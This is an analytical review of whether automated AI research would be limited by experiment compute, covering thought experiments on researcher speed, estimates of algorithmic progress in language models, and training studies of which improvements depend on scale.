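| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | today's median | today's mix | the world's best |
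| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp all have the same total compute, 10 million chip-years. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The argument is that if moving down from NormalCorp to SlowCorp slows progress tenfold, moving up to AutomatedCorp should speed it up at least as much. Greenblatt's best guess is a factor of 20. AutomatedCorp stands for a lab whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, so the argument is meant to show that such a lab could speed up greatly without more chips.

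By the same guess, SlowCorp would make up to a tenth of NormalCorp's yearly progress in its one week. That is about five weeks' worth, so it would progress up to five times as fast as NormalCorp. It would need 50 times as many chips to do so, though it would also have fewer and weaker researchers.

The comparison doesn't isolate serial time, because the number and quality of researchers also change. It also leaves out any difficulty SlowCorp would have in spreading its training runs over more chips, including the limits set by batch size and communication. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objects that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher but methods designed for a far lower ratio. In a world that had always worked this way, labs would have automated their searches and learned to finish large runs in a day. Assuming that SlowCorp uses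 today's methods therefore exaggerates the loss, and so the gain inferred from it.

Greenblatt and Lifland's best defence of the symmetry is that a human lab could itself be the slow company in someone else's comparison. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people could make the same argument, and would be right to expect a large gain from reaching human speed. There is no obvious reason why the gains should stop exactly there. This is a good reply to anyone who merely assumes that they do, but it is no longer convincing once there is evidence of how a lab's time divides between thinking and training.

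A simpler thought experiment keeps OpenAI's chips fixed but has its researchers think ten times more slowly, with the best of them only as good as its median technical employee today. If that lab would make a tenth of the progress OpenAI makes now, then researchers who think ten times faster than today's, and are all as good as today's best, should make about ten times as much.

People who think near-frontier experiments are the scarce input reply that the slow researchers wouldn't ask for more chips, because they couldn't write code fast enough to use the ones they had. Real researchers do ask for more, they argue, so real labs are in a different position and might gain much less from faster thinking. Their central point is right, though slightly overstated, since even slow researchers could use extra chips for automated searches or for running every test at a larger size. In the six-week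 chain, researchers working ten times more slowly would need 180 days instead of 18 for the human work, and the chain would take nearly five times as long. Researchers working ten times faster would shorten the chain only to 26 days, a 1.6-fold speedup.

So the symmetry fails for a fixed chain of experiments. Fast researchers could partly restore it by using their extra thinking time to design smaller or better experiments, but nobody has measured how much that would save. The thought experiments are a good argument that time to think between experiments is valuable and that chips are a poor replacement for it, but they give little support to any particular number, such as 10 or 20.

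### How strong the limit is now

Serial training time only weakly limits small tests. They take between minutes and a couple of days, often less than the human work around them, and a lab can run hundreds at once. Serial time limits confirming runs and reinforcement learning on long tasks much more, because a single result can take weeks. It matters most for problems that appear only in a final run, because a lab that trains for several months at a time gets very few chances a year to learn from them.

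More chips shorten a stream of research while batches are below the critical size, so Trammell's claim that only technical advances can do this is too strong. But if ten times as much compute makes a typical chain only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, most of the benefit has to come from running more chains at once, and that benefit shrinks when the chains duplicate each other's work.

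## Measurements of how fast algorithms have improved

If more experiments lead to more discoveries, algorithms should improve faster when labs get more compute. Labs rarely publish how fast their algorithms improve, so outside researchers estimate it from released models. The basic method is to find a later model that performs as well as an earlier one but took less compute to train, and to count the reduction in compute as progress.

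### From image recognition to language models

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented 15 popular image-recognition models and compared them with AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

The estimated pace of algorithmic progress depends on the accuracy that researchers choose as the target. If the target is easy, an early model can reach it just by getting bigger, so newer methods seem to save little compute. If it is hard, the early model might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so the saving looks enormous. Epoch AI found that the choice of target can change the estimated pace about tenfold.

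In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted one equation to about a hundred image-recognition models instead of relying on a single target. They found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu attributed about 45% of the field's progress to more training compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

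Ho et al. (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did something similar for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They added the date to the usual scaling law:

$$L = e + \frac{a}{p^{m}}\exp(-ut) + \frac{b}{d^{n}}\exp(-vt)$$

As before, *L* is the loss, *p* the number of parameters and *d* the number of training tokens. The variable *t* is the model's publication date in years. The constants *u* and *v* measure how fast the avoidable error shrinks over time for models of a fixed size. A year of progress reduces the last term as much as multiplying the training data by exp(*v*/*n*) would, so *v*/*n* is the yearly growth rate of data efficiency. Similarly, *u*/*m* is the yearly growth rate of parameter efficiency, and the two rates add up to the growth rate of the accumulated compute multiplier.

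By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with an uncertainty interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Researchers usually quote the total gain from 2012 to 2023 as about 22,000-fold. Even so, Ho et al. found that growth in training compute had improved language models more than better algorithms had.

### Current estimates

Long-run comparisons are difficult because the best models soon get nearly full marks on any one benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. A model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. This method can compare a weak model with a strong one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach.

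They then related capability, *C*, to training compute, *F*:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes trained with the same recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

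The result is very sensitive to *k*. The Llama 2 models give a *k* of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly improvement, while the Llama 3.1 models give a *k* of 0.12 and a twentyfold improvement. With the statistical error within each family included, the estimates range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement.

Higher estimates come from tracking the least training compute that any model has used to reach each level of capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates that this amount falls 16-fold a year at the typical level and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average across levels. Each trend line is based on only a few models, which can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute.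 If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall more than 200-million-fold.

Epoch AI's Anson Ho reviewed these estimates in February 2026 and gave a best guess of tenfold improvement a year. It includes the training stages after pretraining, which most of the statistical estimates cover poorly because labs seldom publish how much compute those stages use.

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
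|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 15 image-recognition models | 1.7-fold | depends heavily on the target |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | about 100 image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho et al., 2024 | 231 language models | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | language models on a common scale | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | cheapest model at each capability level | 16-fold (median) | 2 to 200 |
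| Anson Ho, 2026 | judgement based on earlier estimates | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The last two ranges are 80% intervals, and MIRI's overall guess is 20-fold. The 2024 range looks too narrow, since a later calculation with updated data gave a range of 1.5- to 64-fold.

The later estimates use different methods and count more kinds of improvement, so comparing them with the earlier ones doesn't show that algorithms now improve faster than they did ten years ago. Two simpler checks support the lower estimates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as its 2020 model GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold improvement a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year.

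Ho also doubts that new algorithms account for all of the measured gain. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not that different. Besides better training data, scale-dependent improvements may explain a large part of the measured gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gain up to 2023 to these improvements.

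### When every input grows at once

These estimates measure how fast algorithms improved, but they can't show why. The date in Ho et al.'s equation stands in for everything that changed from year to year, including the number of researchers, the compute for experiments and the money spent on data. Cunningham and colleagues compare measured algorithmic progress to productivity in economics, which is the growth left after economists account for the inputs they can measure.

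A commenter on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a discussion of Erdil and Besiroglu's work, argues that algorithmic progress is really just compute, because better algorithms come from running many experiments. Erdil and Besiroglu credit 45% to compute, but that figure covers only the compute used to train each published model, so the criticism is fair. The commenter also claims that algorithmic progress would stop if compute stopped growing. This goes beyond the evidence, because there has never been a period when compute stopped growing but the number of researchers kept rising.

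Tadepalli cites growth of about 2.3-fold a year in OpenAI's staff and 3.7-fold in compute spending. If algorithms improve threefold a year, any of the explanations in the table can fit the past perfectly in the growth model for ideas, given a suitable ratio *λ*/*β*. The explanations differ only in what they predict if the growth rate of compute halves, from 3.7-fold to 1.9-fold a year, while staff keeps growing as before.

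| What drives progress | Pace so far | Long-run pace after compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute alone | 3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Two thirds compute, one third researchers | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| Researchers alone | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| Ideas that arrive with time, whatever labs spend | 3-fold | 3-fold |

To separate the effects of research compute and staff on algorithmic progress, researchers need data from a period when the two grew at clearly different rates than before, or a comparison between labs with different mixes of them. More data of the same kind won't be enough, even if the estimates become very precise.

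### Whitfill's correction

The estimated pace may also be wrong. Ho et al.'s equation assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms on any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that labs' algorithms differ in quality, and that a lab can take the quality of its own into account when it decides how large a model to train.

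This error can make the estimate of algorithmic progress too low or too high. If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the equation attributes too much of the improvement to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. But a lab with better algorithms might beat its rivals with a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a larger one. In that case the equation attributes too little to data and overestimates algorithmic progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true growth rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and algorithm quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

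Whitfill argues that Ho et al. actually overstate the rate of progress, based on the exponent on data, *n*. Ho et al.'equation gives an *n* of about 0.04, but experiments that hold the algorithms fixed put it at about 0.37. Because the rate of progress is *v*/*n*, using 0.37 divides the rate by about nine.

The correction applies to the yearly growth rate, so its effect compounds. If it applied to the whole estimate and not only to data efficiency, the compute needed for a given result would halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months, and the gain from 2012 to 2023 would be about threefold instead of 22,000-fold.

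That is hard to believe, because gpt-oss-20b is so much better than GPT-3. Whitfill calls the calculation "very much a first-pass argument", since the two exponents come from different sets of models and could differ for many other reasons. Ho, the 2024 paper's lead author, still calls it a potentially devastating rebuttal.

The sixfold estimate from 2025 is less vulnerable, because Ho and colleagues took *k* from models that share a recipe, much as an experiment would. When they fitted all models together instead, *k* rose to 0.22 and the estimate fell from sixfold to 2.7-fold a year. This error is in the opposite direction from the one Whitfill suspects. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute. The main estimate avoids this problem but depends on just 12 Llama models.

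### Whether progress sped up with compute

A change in pace would be more informative than a steady trend if it coincided with a change in one of the inputs. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change in pace in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity. It then fitted the curves only to earlier data and compared how well they predicted the next six months.

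Three of the four measures showed an acceleration. The curve that did best across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. In November, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reported that the frontier had risen 14 points a year on the capabilities index since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

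*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had already found that the pace nearly doubled from April 2024. That result is weaker evidence, because the same method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that contained none.

The exception was WeirdML, on which a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the tasks that labs have recently trained them for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

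The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Mathematics also stood out in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which used earlier models to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. The estimates still held for later models on four of six benchmarks, but the attainable score in mathematical reasoning kept rising.

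Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which suggests that methods and data contributed more to the acceleration than larger training runs did. Part of the gain came from letting models use more compute on each answer, which is different from needing less compute to train them. Epoch can't separate the effects of longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, because all three arrived within a few months of each other.

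The timing of the speedup in capabilities fits a new training method better than a change in chip supply. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024, so capabilities sped up as supply growth slowed. The 2023 surge may have helped after a delay, since labs had to install the chips and run experiments on them. But in the growth model, with the values used earlier, the boost from a one-off surge halves within months, and reasoning models have kept up their faster pace for two years. This is only weak evidence against compute as the cause, because nobody has published yearly figures for experiment compute at the labs that made the discoveries, and inventing reasoning models may have required a lot of it.

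A comparison between labs suggests the same thing. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the frontier trend by company and finds that only OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024. Anthropic's stayed on its old trend until late 2025, then sped up by a similar factor of about two. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up was the same one-time gain from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier. Many people instead attribute it to coding agents that help with AI research.

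If that is right, each lab's pace changed when it adopted a particular method, and the frontier hasn't sped up twice. But the data are sparse, and compute could still have caused the later change, since Anthropic's spending on research compute was also rising steeply. The pace may have changed again since then. On the capabilities index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points in September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, a score that Epoch AI notes is above the earlier trend for reasoning models. One or two releases are too few to establish a new pace.

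### Private methods or more compute

If a lab's experiments gave it discoveries that its rivals lacked, its models should do better than others trained with the same compute at the same time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looks for such advantages in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to the model's training compute, release period and developer, and attributes whatever these don't explain to the individual model.

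At the frontier, training compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. Between Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best models of the first and last periods, training compute rose about 5,000-fold. That increase alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. Progress shared by all developers contributed about a quarter as much as compute, and private methods about a tenth as much. But GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, which cancelled out those two contributions.

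Shared progress reduced compute requirements 7.5-fold between the first period and the last, or about 3.5-fold a year. In the regression, nearly all of this progress came before mid-2024, and none came between the second period and the third, which ended in March 2025. The sample leaves out reasoning models, so it misses the main advance of those months. Mertens and colleagues report that frontier progress depends less on scale when they include the ten reasoning models they had excluded, though scale remains the largest factor.

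Private methods seem to matter much more for small models. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as the baseline group of small developers. Microsoft and Nvidia were the most efficient, ahead of the frontier labs. OpenAI had about a tenfold advantage, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no advantage. 01.AI, a much smaller Chinese company, had a 23-fold advantage. Efficiency also varied within companies, by a factor of 41 between the models at the 90th and 10th percentiles.

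These gaps overstate differences in invention, because distillation and synthetic data make small models, such as Microsoft's Phi models, look more efficient than they are. For closed models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, the compute figures are outside estimates with large errors. Whitfill's objection also applies here, because developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are.

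Even so, these data show no sign that the labs with the most chips had the best methods for their size. Their experiments may have produced discoveries that soon spread to everyone else, or improvements that help only very large models, which few others train. A simpler possibility is that the extra experiments added little, and this comparison can't tell us which explanation is right. Larger training runs did produce better models without any new ideas, which gives labs a strong reason to buy chips apart from faster discovery.

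The companies themselves probably have better evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish the data. Training compute changes little over a few months, so a lab can compare an old recipe with a new one at nearly the same scale. If a lab published a few years of these comparisons, along with its experiment compute and number of researchers, the data could show whether the pace of algorithmic progress changes with either.

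## Training experiments on whether improvements depend on scale

When a lab compares an old recipe with a new one at a single scale, it learns how much the new recipe helps there, but not how much it would help a far larger model. Whether improvements depend on scale strongly affects the value of experiment compute. If an improvement is visible only in large runs, a lab needs near-frontier experiments to find it, and labs with more chips should find more. Small tests are enough for improvements that also appear in small runs.

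Controlled training experiments can measure this directly, though outside the big labs researchers can afford them only with small models.

### Taking a small Transformer apart

Hans Gundlach and six colleagues, most of them at MIT, ran the most detailed experiments of this kind for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a 3.6-million-parameter model that used the Transformer design, as nearly all current language models do. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

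| Component | Newer choice | Older choice | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps signals inside the model at a stable size | before each layer | after each layer | 1.87 |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW | plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| How the model marks each token's position | rotary | sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function, a simple operation inside each layer | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
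| Schedule for the size of each adjustment | cosine | inverse square root | under 1.05 |

They then reversed every change in the table at once, except the optimiser, which gave them a "retro" Transformer much like the 2017 original. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They found a similar shortfall when they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

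Gundlach and colleagues explain this by analogy with a car. A Model T engine may run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Similarly, removing one modern component from a modern design exaggerates that component's value. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the measured gains come from curves fitted to many runs. Individual training runs give the modern Transformer a gain of 2.7 instead of 1.33 over the retro one, and 5.9 instead of 7.9 over the LSTM. By either method, multiplying published gains together overstates their total.

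Including rough estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenization and one more design change brings the total to about 76-fold. Ho et al. estimate the gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. Either that estimate is far too high or some improvements help large models much more than small ones.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads text one token at a time. It updates a fixed-size summary after every token, so it can't recover a detail that the summary has lost. A Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the tokens before it, and in training it processes a whole passage at once.

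Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million, tuning the size of the parameter adjustments separately for each design. They fitted this curve to the best results at each level of compute:

$$L - e = k\,C^{-\gamma}$$

*L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *e* is the loss that no model can avoid, which was set at 1.9. The exponent *γ* is the slope of the line on a graph with logarithmic axes. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute removes about 19% of the Transformer's avoidable loss and about 14% of the LSTM's.

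When two methods have different slopes, no single compute multiplier describes the gap between them. Setting their losses equal gives

$$M \propto C^{\,\gamma_{\text{new}}/\gamma_{\text{old}} - 1}$$

where *M* is the multiplier and *C* is the compute spent on the new method. If the slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the multiplier is the same at every size. For the Transformer and the LSTM the exponent is about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the measured range, the advantage was 7.9-fold when the target was an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29-fold when it was 2.5.

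The retro Transformer's slope was 0.089, nearly the same as the modern one's. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain from the newer components as constant. That is reasonable within their data, but over a ten-million-fold increase in compute, the small difference in slope would double the multiplier.

### Dividing compute between parameters and text

The other scale-dependent improvement is a correction to how developers split a given amount of compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model bigger. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. With 100 times the compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model 29 times bigger and gives it 3.5 times as much text, while the Chinchilla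 rule multiplies both by about ten.

The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team studied. At larger sizes, Kaplan's rule produces a model much too big for its training text, and the waste grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues used Chinchilla's published scaling law to calculate how much switching to the Chinchilla rule improves compute efficiency, without training any new models. They calculated a multiplier of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs and about 18 at 10²⁴. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and the Chinchilla rule afterwards, which is unknown for many models.

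### How much rests on extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a notable 2023 model. Because the gains from separate improvements multiply rather than add, the researchers assigned each improvement a share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Multiplier at 2023 compute | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, trained by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
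| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Newer components and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, all the listed changes together might yield only about a 20-fold gain, so developers of very small models gained little over the decade compared with the thousands-fold gain at the frontier.

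These numbers are much less certain than they look in the table. The usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens puts the largest Transformer run at about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and the fits use only points above 10¹⁶. The slopes are therefore fitted over a roughly twentyfold range of compute, and the 2023 figure lies some 65,000 times beyond it. With the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs held fixed, narrowing the gap between the two slopes by 25% lowers the total to 485-fold, and widening it by 25% raises the total to 35,860-fold. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 6,930-fold, twice the latest figure. The two changes account for most of the gain in all these cases, so their share varies less than the total.

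The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. Gundlach and colleagues gave it one layer, which beat two in their tests, and dropped a standard safeguard against overfitting because the model did better without it. But researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, and Gundlach's team acknowledges that more tuning could narrow the gap. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern descendant of the LSTM performs competitively with Transformers, so reading text in order is not enough to explain the older LSTM's shallow slope.

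The 88% share for scale-dependent improvements may also be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have far more parameters for the same compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that the advantage grows with compute, and predicts a gain of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOPs for a model that uses about 3% of its parameters at a time. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's post about the work, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, explains that some studies find a smaller advantage because mixture-of-experts and standard models need very different amounts of text per active parameter, and comparisons that ignore this put one of them at a disadvantage.

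### Two sizes of a small GPT

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, an earlier paper by a University of Chicago team led by Jack Sanderson, divides improvements into "compute-independent" ones, which help about equally at every model size, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help little or even hurt in small models. The team estimated gains from published papers, then tested five methods in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

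In the published results, the compute-dependent improvements are the larger ones. The Transformer was worth 20- to 50-fold and mixture-of-experts 7- to 11-fold, while rotary position encoding and layer normalisation, both compute-independent, were worth about 1.7-fold each. The team's own training runs produced these multipliers:

| Method | Class | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
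|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, which moves less data within the chip | independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which needs less memory | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, in which tokens consult fewer earlier tokens | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

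The labels fit these results badly. The combined gain from the supposedly independent methods fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size, and the dependent methods only caught up with the baseline. The paper's table is also inconsistent. In the larger model, both dependent methods finished with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the team's own definition should give a multiplier above 1. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs stopped after 50,000 of the about 600,000 steps in full training. The team left out mixture-of-experts because it was too hard to fit into models this small.

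In a guest article for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson, a co-author of the paper, wrote that the largest advances needed a lot of compute "to develop and validate". The experiments don't establish this, because they measured how much known methods help at two sizes, not how much compute it takes to find a method. The paper itself is worded more carefully and notes that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent improvements in small experiments.

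### Optimisers and the trouble with tuning

Researchers have disagreed for more than a year about whether the gains from one family of optimisers persist in larger models. This is despite the fact that better optimisers should be among the easiest improvements to test, because a researcher can change the rule for adjusting parameters without changing the model's architecture.

The standard rule, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately, while newer rules such as Muon adjust a layer's parameters together, as a table of numbers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals, each tuned separately, in models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best rivals were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. The paper's fitted curves predicted that Muon would do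 slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

The experiments also showed that other papers had claimed twofold gains because a popular test setup used a poor value for AdamW's learning rate. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the parameters, and correcting it alone made AdamW twice as fast in a model of 100 million parameters.

Three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argued that the gains had shrunk because of poor tuning. The best settings change with model size, and researchers rarely have the compute to search for them again in a big model. With settings adjusted by a rule derived from theory, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rule, the advantage quickly vanished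 as the models grew. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% error in the loss can become a 40% error in the estimated compute, so small tuning mistakes can hide an improvement or create the appearance of one.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that the decline was avoidable. The researchers kept the norm (overall size) of each weight matrix fixed during training. With this change, Muon was 20–30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, measured by how much data each needed to reach the same loss. Ordinary Muon was only about 10% faster. The modified version also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, though the researchers chose the settings for that test by hand.

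Other gains do disappear at larger scale. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that two simple optimisers, Lion and Signum, could beat AdamW in small models with large batches but lost that advantage at 720 million parameters. Some apparent gains were very small to begin with. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, re-examined a variant of Muon that seemed to save a third of the compute, a multiplier of 1.52. Properly tuning both versions reduced the multiplier to 1.03. The small remaining advantage grew with model size, although the largest model tested used only 15 million parameters at a time.

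Developers have adopted Muon for very large models. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, all from Chinese companies, among the models trained with it. These companies' use of Muon suggests that it still helps at that size, but doesn't show how much.

A lab needs more than one pair of runs to compare two methods fairly. Researchers have to tune both methods at several model sizes before they can tell whether an improvement depends on scale or only appears to because the baseline was badly tuned. Extra experiment compute helps with this even when every model is small.

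### Measuring a slope in small runs

The retro Transformer's slope was almost the same as the modern one's, and many researchers think that design changes rarely affect the slope. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that general features of language models fix the exponents, so that avoidable loss falls in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute, and changes to design or data affect only the coefficient in front. On this view, most multipliers are constant across scales. They can still be valuable, because cutting the coefficient by 5% lowers avoidable loss as much as using 1.36 times the compute. Liu and Gore support the theory with published results from several families of Transformers, but acknowledge that it needs more testing.

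Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found changes that seem to affect the slope. In one, training starts with a shallower model. Partway through, the researchers copy its middle layers, stack the copies on top and continue training the deeper model. Combined with a small change to how signals pass between blocks of layers, this gave a multiplier of 1.30 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and 1.55 at 10²⁰.

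The team then checked whether the trend continued. They fitted curves to smaller runs on a second dataset and used them to predict the loss of a 7.4-billion-parameter model, which they then trained with eight times the compute of the largest of those runs. Its loss was slightly lower than predicted. The fitted curves give a multiplier of 1.8 at that size and 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOPs, but only the first figure is near the data. The check is also incomplete, because the researchers didn't train a standard model at the larger size and had to extrapolate its loss.

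Their method depended on careful tuning. The change in signal passing no longer improved the slope when they used the settings of a standard Transformer. Earlier researchers may have missed such effects because of inadequate tuning, rather than because their models were too small.

### Whether discovery needs large runs

People often confuse three claims: that gains grow with scale, that researchers need scale to discover them, and that growth in compute by itself produces measured progress. The evidence that gains can grow with scale is good for the Transformer and fairly good for mixture-of-experts, but it doesn't imply that researchers need large training runs to discover those gains.

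Gundlach and colleagues' own work is a counterexample, because they measured the difference in slope behind 72% of their reconstructed gain using models of under 30 million parameters. Their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, for a total of 576 chip-hours. A thousand such studies would take a fifth of the chip-hours in DeepSeek-V3's final run, and V100s are much weaker than the chips DeepSeek used. The better design was already nearly eight times as efficient at the smallest scale, so a researcher would have noticed it even without measuring a slope. Chen and colleagues' runs were bigger but still small by a lab's standards, since one H100 running at 40% of its top speed can do 10²⁰ FLOPs in about 70 hours.

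This looks easier in hindsight than it was, because these researchers already had promising designs to compare. It is harder to identify an improvement that hurts small models. Suppose a method has a multiplier of 0.7 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and the multiplier rises by 15% with each tenfold increase in compute. The method would break even between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs and reach nearly 1.9 at 10²⁵. A researcher who tested only one small size would drop it. Tests at 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs could reveal the trend, with multipliers of 0.61, 0.70 and 0.81, but only if tuning errors were well below 15%. Xin found an error of nearly 50% in the comparison of Muon variants.

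Gundlach and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that limits on compute make it harder to discover improvements as well as to use them. Their experiments show why a single small test can mislead, but they don't show that a series of small tests must. Tom Davidson's view that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments fits the evidence better. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. This is a good argument that rich labs can look for scale-dependent improvements more easily than universities can, but a weak argument that they need near-frontier experiments to do so.

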